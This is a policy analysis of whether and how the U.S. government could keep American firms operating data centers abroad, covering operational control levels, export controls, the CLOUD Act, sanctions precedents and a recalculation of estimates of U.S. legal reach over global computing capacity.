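# Keeping U.S. firms as operators of data centers abroad: policy options, constraints and the choice of locations

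## What operating a data center abroad involves and where the proposal comes from

The operator of a data center is the company that runs its facility or provides the cloud service in it. American companies operate many data centers outside the United States. A government can regulate its own companies even when they act in another country, so an American operator gives the U.S. government some legal reach into a data center abroad, whoever owns the building. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) suggested that U.S. policymakers look for ways to keep American firms operating data centers in strategic places, but left it to later research to identify those ways and places. The suggestion's value depends first on what an operator does, which varies considerably from site to site.

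### The site and the companies in it

A data center houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Each computer is a node, and nodes that work together form a cluster. In an AI data center, the nodes carry accelerators, which are chips designed for the huge numbers of simple parallel calculations that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers train and run the most advanced models in facilities with tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing power.

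This concentration raises a site's power and cooling needs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes sites that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. A rack, the cabinet that holds the nodes, needs liquid cooling once it uses more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, because air alone cannot carry the heat away. Training also links thousands of accelerators so tightly that a developer cannot easily move the job elsewhere. Controlling even one large site therefore has value, because other sites may lack the spare power and cooling to replace it.

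Several companies usually have a role in a data center abroad. In a hypothetical one near Lisbon, the city owns the land and leases it to a Portuguese infrastructure company, which owns the building and has bought 8,000 accelerators for it. An American firm runs the power and cooling, maintains the machines and sells the computing through its own cloud service, so it is both the facility operator and the cloud provider. The tenant is a Japanese AI company that rents all 8,000 accelerators for 90 days to train a model, and later rents some of them again to run it. The end customer is a chain of Spanish hospitals, which pays the Japanese company to use the model and may never learn where it runs.

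Other sites divide these roles differently. The largest cloud companies own and operate data centers around the world and commonly bill their customers for each hour of GPU time, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes. Elsewhere a property company may run the cooling while a separate cloud firm rents the hall and fills it with its own servers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) distinguishes a data center's owner from its operator, and requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report both names.

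### Four steps of operational control

The tasks that a technology firm can take on at a site fall into four levels. The table lists what a firm at each level can normally see, refuse and switch off.

| Step | Sees | Can refuse | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running power, cooling and physical security | Power draw, heat, who enters the building | Entry, extra space, extra power | A hall or the whole site |
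| Administering the machines | How hard each chip works, traffic between nodes, faults | Access to particular machines | Single nodes or whole clusters |
| Running the cloud software, with its accounts, encryption keys and updates | Customer names, payment details, hardware ordered, hours used | New accounts, large orders | One customer's account or one running job |
| Only licensing technology or giving support | What the local operator passes on | New licenses, updates, repairs | Usually nothing that already runs |

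Most of what outsiders know about the first three rows comes from Heim and colleagues, who interviewed commercial providers and read their privacy policies. Their study covers companies that provide computing but not those that only license it, so the last row is approximate and individual contracts will differ from it.

The European Commission calls a company that runs only the facility a colocation operator. The operator manages and sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, while its customers install and manage their own servers. EUDCA, the trade association of European data center companies, says that colocation operators are strictly separated from those servers and cannot make clients report what goes wrong inside them. The association was arguing against a reporting duty, but the division of labor it describes matches the legal definition. Heim and colleagues, however,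 cite experiments in which software recognized the kind of computing job from its power draw alone, about as well as other software did from fuller measurements. A facility operator might therefore work out that a large model is being trained in a hall without knowing for whom. If the operator cut the power to stop the training, it would stop every customer in the hall.

The company that administers the machines can observe their use more closely. It installs security patches, keeps customers' systems apart and grants or withdraws access to particular nodes. It can also measure how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues report an experiment in which classifiers trained on such measurements from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt that accuracy would be as high in a commercial data center, because the researchers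 had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. An error rate of one in twenty may also be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer with something to hide could also disguise its job, though this would probably slow the job down.

Normally, only the firm that runs the cloud software knows who the customers are. It opens their accounts, takes their payment details, logs the addresses from which they connect and records what they rent. Customers can falsify much of their personal information, but they can hardly falsify the hours they rent. The firm can therefore use billing records alone to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. The Japanese tenant near Lisbon has 8,000 accelerators for 90 days, which makes 8,000 × 90 × 24, or about 17.3 million accelerator-hours. If each chip performs at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the total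 is at most 17.3 million × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and no single training run on that site in that period can have used more. Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting, and it doesn't require looking at the tenant's files.

Providers design their services so that they cannot ordinarily inspect a customer's code or data. They can close an account, and often do, but Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could not block a particular model without seeing what the customer was running. Encryption can limit their access further. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the data. Microsoft still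 runs the service, so it can still stop serving the customer.

A firm that provides only licenses and support no longer controls the equipment directly. The chip designer Nvidia sells complete computing sites, which it calls "AI factories", often to national telecommunications companies that then run them. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries, as of June 2026, in which Nvidia had led or supported such a project. Such a supplier can withhold future deliveries or updates, but machines already installed keep working, at least for a time, unless the licensed software has to connect to its maker before it starts.

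A firm can skip steps on the ladder. A cloud company that rents its hall, for example, controls the accounts and perhaps the machines, while someone else controls the main power switch. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either runs a data center's operations or provides cloud services, and they leave out companies that supply only money or hardware. Their definition covers the first three steps, so it groups a firm that manages cooling plants with one that holds the customer list, even though the two would give very different help to a government that wants to know who trained a model. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. An operator's nationality affects legal sovereignty, but operational sovereignty depends on which step of the ladder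 the operator occupies.

At the site near Lisbon, the American firm's control over the Japanese tenant depends on which jobs the firm does. Suppose Washington orders it to stop serving the tenant. The firm knows who the tenant is, can tell that a large training run is under way, and can end it by closing one account, although Portugal might order it to do the opposite. Now suppose the contract runs out and the Portuguese owner puts a national telecommunications company in charge of the machines and accounts, while the American firm stays on to license the cloud software and answer technical questions. The chips, software and tenant are the same, but the American firm can now only stop sending updates. If it had kept the power and cooling instead, it could shut down the hall, but that would also cut off the Spanish hospitals and everyone else whose work runs there, and the firm would have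 no customer records to show to anybody.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which Richardson and colleagues presented in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The paper is mainly a count of data center projects outside the United States. Its dataset covers 775 projects and includes the operator's nationality where Richardson and colleagues could find it. The proposal takes up one sentence of their discussion of U.S. policy. They write that policymakers could explore ways to "encourage firms to retain operational roles in strategic locations" in order to preserve or expand the influence of American operators. In the next sentence they add that the topic "warrants further research" and point to the statements about motives and setbacks that they had gathered from public sources.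 They do not name a policy instrument or a country, or estimate the cost, but they expect that Washington would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

Their reason for raising the idea concerns advanced AI chips, which are subject to U.S. export controls. Under these rules, a company needs the government's permission, called an export license, before it sends a listed item to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), they can cover items that a foreign company makes entirely abroad with U.S. technology, and they can apply throughout a chip's working life, including when one owner transfers it to another in the same country. BIS controls advanced AI chips because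 it has determined that they could help with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. It has widened the controls in stages since October 2022, chiefly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Richardson and colleagues believe these controls give the United States its farthest-reaching influence over AI development abroad, and that American operators may give it the second farthest-reaching. They worry about how long the controls will remain effective, since they depend on American dominance of key parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and foreign buyers may in time adopt substitutes or rearrange their supply chains to avoid American rules. The controls also reduce American companies' sales, which conflicts with the aim of selling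 American technology to the world. Influence through American operators does not depend on who made the chips, and it extends to chips already installed abroad, which a ban on further shipments would not affect.

The two levers are less separate than this otherwise sound argument suggests. Richardson and colleagues themselves found U.S.-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information about the chips. If customers choose American operators partly because those operators can get the best American chips, a good substitute for those chips would weaken both levers. The Chinese company Huawei sells both AI chips and cloud services, and a country that buys one may well buy the other. If other chips replaced American ones, American operators would remain mainly where customers value their cloud services for reasons other than access to chips.

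The law has also changed since 2025. BIS had concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing over a network did not fall under its export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in a third country. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license, Morrison Foerster notes. Export controls therefore now apply to some installed chips too. This slightly reduces the operators' special value but also gives them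 a new use, since someone has to know who the customers are and the firm that runs the accounts usually does.

### What it means to retain a role

Richardson and colleagues do not define "retain", and the word can cover more than one situation. The most obvious is an American firm that already runs a site and might leave because the contract ends or the business is no longer profitable. The word could also cover sites that nobody runs yet. Keeping a presence in a country that is building quickly means winning some of the new contracts, and Richardson and colleagues write of preserving or expanding influence, which allows for this reading.

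The third situation is the handover to a local partner, as in the second half of the Lisbon example. It is the easiest to miss because the American brand and much of the American technology may stay in place. Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish clouds that the American provider runs itself, with added technical protections for local data, from clouds that a national company runs with the provider's technology. American cloud companies sell sovereign arrangements of this kind to keep their access to foreign markets, even though they cost more and are harder to run. A handover can be a success for the company because it keeps a customer it might otherwise have lost, but the United States may still lose an American operator.

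## What an American operator lets the U.S. government do

When an American firm hands the operation of a data center to a local partner, the United States loses whatever it could have demanded of that firm as the operator. International law gives the United States broad grounds to regulate American companies abroad, but Congress and the agencies have used only part of that authority to impose duties, and host countries have sometimes overridden those duties.

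### Territory and nationality

The usual American reference on the subject is the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that, under the Restatement's rules, a country may make law for a person, thing or activity with which it has a "genuine connection".

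Governments most often base their jurisdiction over data centers on territory. Richardson and colleagues write that the territorial principle gives a country jurisdiction over conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. Portugal can therefore regulate the data center near Lisbon, whoever runs it. Under the nationality principle, a country may also regulate what its own nationals, including companies, do abroad. The Restatement's notes, which a Japanese research group translated in *アメリカ合衆国対外関係法第4リステイトメント（3）* (2025), class nationality among the oldest and least disputed grounds for jurisdiction.

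Both claims can be valid at once, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them. The previous edition of the Restatement required a country to weigh its interests against those of other countries. The fourth edition dropped this duty on the grounds that government practice offered too little support for it. Ryngaert, in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, criticizes the new edition for relying more on limits in U.S. law and less on international ones. The change matters to a firm under contradictory orders. If Washington tells the American operator near Lisbon to drop its Japanese tenant and Portugal tells it to keep serving that tenant, international law does not settle which order takes priority.

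The Restatement also separates the power to make law from the powers to apply it in court and to compel obedience. A firm's U.S. nationality supports making law that covers its conduct abroad, but U.S. officials normally need Portugal's consent to enforce anything in Portugal. They do not need that consent to act against what the firm has in the United States, such as its headquarters, bank accounts and managers.

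It can be hard to decide whether an operator is American because each country sets its own test for a company's nationality. The most common tests are where the company was incorporated and where it has its seat or central management. A branch of an American firm is part of that firm, but a subsidiary incorporated in Portugal and managed from Lisbon is Portuguese on both tests. The U.S. government can still order the American parent to use its control over the subsidiary. Congress can also pass a statute that covers foreign companies under American control, as it did in 1991 when it extended the ban on employment discrimination to U.S. citizens working abroad. That statute makes an exception where the host country's law requires the discrimination.

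U.S. sanctions on Cuba and Iran cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies, while most other sanctions programs cover American companies and their branches but not subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. According to the Restatement's notes, some governments doubt that a country may base export controls on any test of a company's nationality other than where it is incorporated or has its registered office.

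American courts also presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. An official who wants something from an operator in Lisbon therefore needs a statute that covers conduct abroad, and no such statute exists for several of the things officials might want.

### What the law supports today

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that provide computing. As securers, these companies would protect AI models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic information on who uses how much computing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers declare about their work. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare this with aviation, where airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Their American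 case study relied on an executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so each role now needs other legal support.

**Keeping records.** U.S. law does not generally require an operator to log how much computing each foreign customer uses. Sanctions rules require companies to keep records of covered transactions for ten years, and export rules require five. An operator's billing system produces most of the useful information anyway, so the government's main difficulty is obtaining the records.

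**Checking customers' declarations.** Sanctions law pushes American companies to check customers' names, because the Treasury can fine them for serving a sanctioned person even unknowingly. The November 2026 chip rule adds a duty to investigate who owns the customers of certain data centers. Neither lets officials make an operator check whether a customer has described its AI model honestly. Heim and colleagues doubt that an operator could do so at present, because without access to the customer's code and data it cannot confirm which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

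**Handing over data.** The main statute, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires communications and cloud companies under U.S. jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid order, wherever the data are stored. Investigators need a legal basis for each order, normally a warrant if they want the contents of messages or files, so the act suits criminal cases better than routine monitoring of AI development. The act does not oblige companies to decrypt data they cannot read, so customers that hold their own encryption keys remain largely protected.

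A local subsidiary does not necessarily prevent such an order, which depends on whether the American company controls the data. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to U.S. authorities without France's agreement. He added that such a case had not arisen.

Intelligence agencies have separate authority under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers (Tan, 2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent computing in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. An American operator in the third country would reduce the advantage of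 renting there, but the size of the reduction is hard to judge from public evidence.

Sanctions give the U.S. government its strongest power over an operator. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to deal with named people or organizations. An American operator must then stop serving them, even if it uses no American chips.

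Under a narrower ban in the export rules, a "U.S. person", which includes a company organized under U.S. law and its foreign branches, needs a license to provide services or other support for certain work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, on missiles, or for foreign military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS advised that the ban could cover helping to train an AI model for such a purpose on behalf of a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The ban applies only if the operator knows about the purpose, and operators usually avoid looking at what their customers run. No statute lets officials order an American operator to cut off an ordinary foreign customer merely because the customer's model seems dangerous.

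**Protecting the site.** No general U.S. law sets security standards for American-run data centers abroad. BIS can attach conditions to a license for the chips, but those conditions are tied to the chips, and BIS could impose the same ones on a foreign operator.

### The customer-identification rule that Commerce did not finish

One proposal would have filled several of these gaps. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models (Arnold & Porter 2024). Commerce published a draft rule in January 2024, with IEEPA among its legal bases (Justia 2024).

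Commerce's proposed rule covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. It would have applied to American providers' services outside the United States and made the providers responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. Commerce could also have restricted access for particular foreign persons or whole countries, according to the National Law Review. These duties would have applied because the provider was American, whatever chips it used.

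Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which contained the plan for reports on AI training. That did not revoke Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still finish the part on customers' identities.

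Later bills in Congress suggest that the gap remains. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said the bill would give companies legal clarity, which implies that some now hesitate to report even the misuse they notice. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and treat remote access to computing as an export. Tan reported in May 2026 that the House had passed it again, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate.

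### How much the operator's nationality adds

An American operator is most useful where the U.S. government would otherwise have no legal authority over a site. At many sites, chip export rules already give it some. The table separates the authority that comes from the operator from the authority that comes from the chip rules. "U.S. chips" here means any chips under U.S. export rules, including foreign-made ones.

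| Site | Hold through the chips | Hold through the operator | What Washington still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. chips, U.S. operator | License needed to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies | CLOUD Act, sanctions, limits on support by U.S. persons | A general right to customer records |
| U.S. chips, foreign operator | The same license requirement | Little, unless the firm has substantial ties to the United States | Quick access to evidence, and penalties that work at once |
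| Foreign chips, U.S. operator | None | The same as for any U.S. operator | A ban on ordinary computing for Chinese companies |
| Foreign chips, foreign operator | None | Little, unless the firm has substantial ties to the United States | Nearly everything, so it must rely on diplomacy or the threat of sanctions |

If the chips are American, the operator's nationality makes little difference to what is prohibited. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule applies even to chip holders who took no part in the original sale. A Portuguese operator could therefore need the same license as an American one before selling a large amount of computing to a Chinese company.

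The larger difference is in officials' access to information. Suppose they suspect the Japanese tenant near Lisbon of renting on behalf of a Chinese parent. They can serve the American operator at its headquarters with an order for its records of the account. A Portuguese operator would hold the same records, but the officials might have to ask Portugal for help or persuade the operator to cooperate.

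The CLOUD Act covers any provider under U.S. jurisdiction, whatever its nationality, so it can reach a foreign company with an office in the United States. But jurisdiction over a foreign company can be harder to establish. According to the Restatement's notes, American courts can hear any claim against a company that was incorporated in the United States or has its principal place of business there. They can usually hear a claim against a foreign company only if it arises from the company's dealings with the place where the court sits.

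Enforcement also differs between foreign and American operators. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), threatens foreign violators with temporary export bans and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These penalties should worry an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but one that already has enough may risk them. By contrast, the government can fine an American company or prosecute its managers at home. Tan cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments. Being able to get records by a simple order is more useful to an agency with few inspectors.

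An American operator adds the most legal reach in the third row, where U.S. rules do not cover the chips and the U.S. government can act only through the operator. Few important sites seem to be in that position now, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in wide use across AI projects. Huawei's Ascend chips are unlikely to increase that number, because an American operator would have good reason to avoid them. BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could violate U.S. export rules, because Huawei had probably had them made with American technology and without a license.

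If companies elsewhere built competitive chips without American technology and American cloud firms installed them, Washington would not automatically be able to stop those firms from serving Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule depends on which chips are used, so an American operator could rent foreign ones to a Chinese company that is not under sanctions, unless the operator knew that the work served a forbidden military or weapons purpose. Congress could change this with a law like the Remote Access Security Act. Until it does, having an American operator mainly lets the government get evidence faster, punish violations more easily and apply sanctions.

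### What happened when governments used this reach

The earliest well-known dispute began in 1964, when Fruehauf-France, a French company two-thirds owned by the American Fruehauf Corporation, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the truck maker Berliet, which planned to sell them to China. The U.S. Treasury told the American parent to stop the deal. The French company's minority directors went to court, arguing that breaking the contract could ruin the business. In 1965 a French court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company, and an appeal court upheld the decision. The sale could then go ahead, and the Treasury accepted that the parent no longer controlled its subsidiary.

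In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried something similar on a larger scale, extending its ban on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. When Dresser France complied, the administration cut it off from American goods and technology. Britain forbade several companies to comply with the American ban. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of another American company, to deliver its equipment, holding that Sensor was a Dutch company and that the nationality principle therefore did not justify the American order. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982.

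Both disputes involved goods in Europe, where local authorities could enforce delivery. A cloud company can close an account from the United States before a court in the host country hears of it, and a later order to restore the service may not undo the damage. The precedents therefore probably understate what Washington could achieve in the first few days. They are a better guide to how a host country might react afterwards, especially if the operator is a locally incorporated subsidiary.

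In December 2013, in what became known as the Microsoft Ireland case, a judge in New York issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to hand them over, although its staff could have retrieved them from the United States. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because Congress had not clearly extended the relevant statute, passed in 1986, to data abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the court had ruled. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the court dismissed the old case. Microsoft's American nationality alone had not been enough for the government to win.

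The SWIFT dispute, by contrast, arose from where data were stored. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, kept copies of its European data at a center in the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed some of these data to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006, and Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken European data-protection law. SWIFT built a new center in Switzerland and, from the beginning of 2010, stopped copying messages sent within Europe to the United States, so the Treasury could no longer obtain them by subpoena. The United States had to negotiate with the European Union for access, and the European Parliament rejected the first agreement. Under the second, which took effect in August 2010, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request.

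Moving the data worked for SWIFT because the American claim depended on where the servers were. It would not work in the same way for customers of an American operator, which remains subject to U.S. law wherever its servers are. A customer who wants to escape that law has to change operators, and more recent disputes have given customers a reason to consider it.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft, however, said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It is therefore unclear who made the final decision about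 the account. Many European officials nonetheless took the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their software. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with a German open-source package.

A global operator has staff, property and customers in many countries, and any of those countries' governments may use them to put pressure on it. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. A few days later, Nayara said, Microsoft cut off its access to email and other services without notice, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and the services returned within days. Microsoft said it had continued to provide its services to Nayara and was talking with the European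 Union about keeping them available. If Nayara's version is right, an American provider interrupted an Indian customer's services because of European law.

### What stays with the host

Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim over a data center does not amount to control of it. Control also depends on whether the company cooperates, what agreements the governments have, and what each government can enforce. In the Lisbon example, Washington can order the American firm's headquarters to close the Japanese company's account, and the firm's engineers can do so from abroad. But the building, power supply and local staff remain in Portugal, where the authorities could order the firm to restore the account, fine it, or have an administrator take over its subsidiary, as the French court did with Fruehauf.

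Without the American firm's passwords and software updates, the administrator might struggle at first. The cloud service could fail or become unsafe to use, and a Portuguese company might need months to rebuild it. But the chips would still be in the hall, and U.S. export rules would still apply to them. The CLOUD Act and sanctions law, however, would no longer apply to the company running them unless it had its own ties to the United States.

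## Counting the foreign computing that U.S. firms operate

How much the United States could lose through handovers like the one near Lisbon depends on how much foreign computing American firms run now. In the most direct estimate, Richardson and colleagues found that American firms operate data centers accounting for 48% of the data center investment they could trace outside the United States. They combined this with a second estimate and concluded that Washington might have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. That figure may be roughly right, but only because one of its larger errors raises it and another lowers it. Most of that capacity is also in the United States, where a policy on who operates data centers abroad would not affect it.

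### How Richardson and colleagues built the dataset

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for existing and planned data centers, supercomputers and cloud services, and found 775 projects in 123 of them. The projects represent about $360 billion of investment. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and the data are best suited to projects announced between 2020 and 2024.

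For each country, the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether it had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies to build them. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They recorded 26 variables for each project, used a script to extract more details from the sources, and reviewed every entry themselves. The question's wording probably favored projects that a government or newspaper had presented as national efforts, which made ordinary commercial data centers easier to miss. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the American share.

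To identify operators, the researchers listed well-known companies, labeled them as operators by default, and then checked each case. The American companies on the list include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM, Equinix, Dell and VMware. Equinix mainly rents out space, power and cooling, Dell is best known for hardware, and VMware sells software that other companies run on their own machines. The published shares do not separate firms that hold customer accounts from firms that only run buildings.

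Few projects disclose how many chips they contain, so Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity. This is better than a simple project count, which would treat a small server hall and a billion-dollar campus as equal. But construction wages and shipping costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and the researchers did not adjust for inflation. A dollar spent on accelerators also buys far more AI computing than a dollar spent on ordinary servers. Many projects have no published value, so they add nothing to the weighted results.

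### Who operates the projects

| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, anywhere | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

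The AI columns cover projects whose sources mentioned AI applications. The third row is included in the second. Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

American firms run only about 140 of the 775 projects, but these tend to be large and account for roughly $173 billion of the investment. In 26 countries, American-run projects made up all the project value with an identified operator. Chinese-run projects did so in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American-run and Chinese-run projects.

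Many more projects involve an American company in some other role, such as owner, funder or hardware supplier. American companies have some role in projects that make up 68% of the value and 93% of the AI value. They are confirmed operators of only 56% of the AI value, which leaves 37% where their role is different or unclear. Host-country operators can account for at most 19 of those 37 percentage points, so at least 18 of the 25 points without an identified operator must involve an American company. Some of these companies may prove to be operators, while others may only have sold the chips.

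Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment value outside the United States, but the share should be about 49%. Their figure appears to be the sum of the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. About four of the five Chinese points, however, come from Chinese firms operating inside China, where they are domestic. Counting these as domestic raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15% and leaves the American share unchanged.

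### From 48% to 76%

To estimate Washington's worldwide reach, Richardson and colleagues took a figure of 54% for the share of computing capacity located in the United States. The United States has a territorial claim over all of that. They then assumed that American firms operate 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

With the 56% share for AI projects, the result is 80%.

This calculation treats all the value without an identified operator as non-American, which is too strict. American firms account for about 75% of the value with a known operator. If the unidentified value divides in the same way, the worldwide total rises to about 88%, and if all of it is American, to about 93%. Neither assumption is very plausible, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google usually publicize their data centers, so projects without a named operator are probably less often American than the rest.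 American firms run only 18 of every 48 projects with a known operator. Dividing the unidentified value in that proportion gives a worldwide total of 82%.

China creates an error in the other direction, because the formula applies the 48% to China even though that figure mainly describes other countries. Chinese projects are badly underreported, and Chinese firms operating in China account for only about 4% of the value in Richardson and colleagues' dataset. Yet China has about a third of non-American capacity, or about 15% of the world total, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*. This market research release is also the source of the 54%.

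A safer assumption is that American firms operate almost nothing in China. If all the unidentified value lies outside China, American firms have 48 of the remaining 96 points, or 50%. The calculation becomes 0.54 + 0.46 × ⅔ × 0.50, or about 69%. The table applies the same correction to the other assumptions.

| Assumption about value without a known operator | Original formula | With no American operators in China |
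|---|---|---|
| None is American | 76% | 69% |
| It divides like the known projects, by number | 82% | 74% |
| It divides like the known projects, by value | 88% | 79% |
| All is American | 93% | 81% |

The 88% and 93% in the middle column are therefore too high. If China has 15% of the world's capacity and American firms run hardly any of it, the capacity that is in the United States or run by American firms elsewhere cannot exceed about 85% of the world total. The original 76% falls inside the corrected range because it omits some American operators in most of the world but counts some in China that do not exist, and these errors offset each other.

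### Problems with the 54%

Richardson and colleagues describe the 54% as the American share of worldwide computing capacity, but Synergy counted only hyperscale data centers, the large sites of 19 major cloud and internet companies, as of the end of 2024. It also measured capacity in megawatts of electricity available to the computing equipment, although a megawatt of new accelerators does much more AI work than a megawatt of old servers.

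Hyperscale sites made up 44% of all data center capacity in early 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. The 54% therefore leaves out more than half of the world's capacity. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the hyperscale share at 48% by the end of 2025, with 20% in non-hyperscale colocation sites and 32% in companies' own facilities. A German manufacturer that runs its own server room, for example, uses no cloud provider that Washington could regulate for the work done there.

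Estimates of the American share of all data centers differ. In *US Data Center Capacity Will ‘Double’ Despite ‘Local’ Concerns* (Haranas, 2026), Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, said the United States would keep more than half of the world's capacity. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* (2026), from the industry body IDCA, gives a lower figure of 43% of global data center power use. Using 43% in the original formula gives 70%. Also using IDCA's figure for China, and assuming no American operators there, gives about 65%.

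The formula also combines two stages of development. Synergy counts sites in operation and says it discounted marketing claims about potential future capacity. Richardson and colleagues include plans, some of which will shrink or fail. The researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia. Large American firms may announce foreign investments years before installing the chips, which would overstate their present share. But a planned project may not yet have named its operator, which would understate the American share.

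### Newer counts of location, ownership and operation

Researchers have since published better data on AI computing in particular, but they do not all count the same thing. The site near Lisbon would be counted as Portuguese by location or ownership, and as American only by operator.

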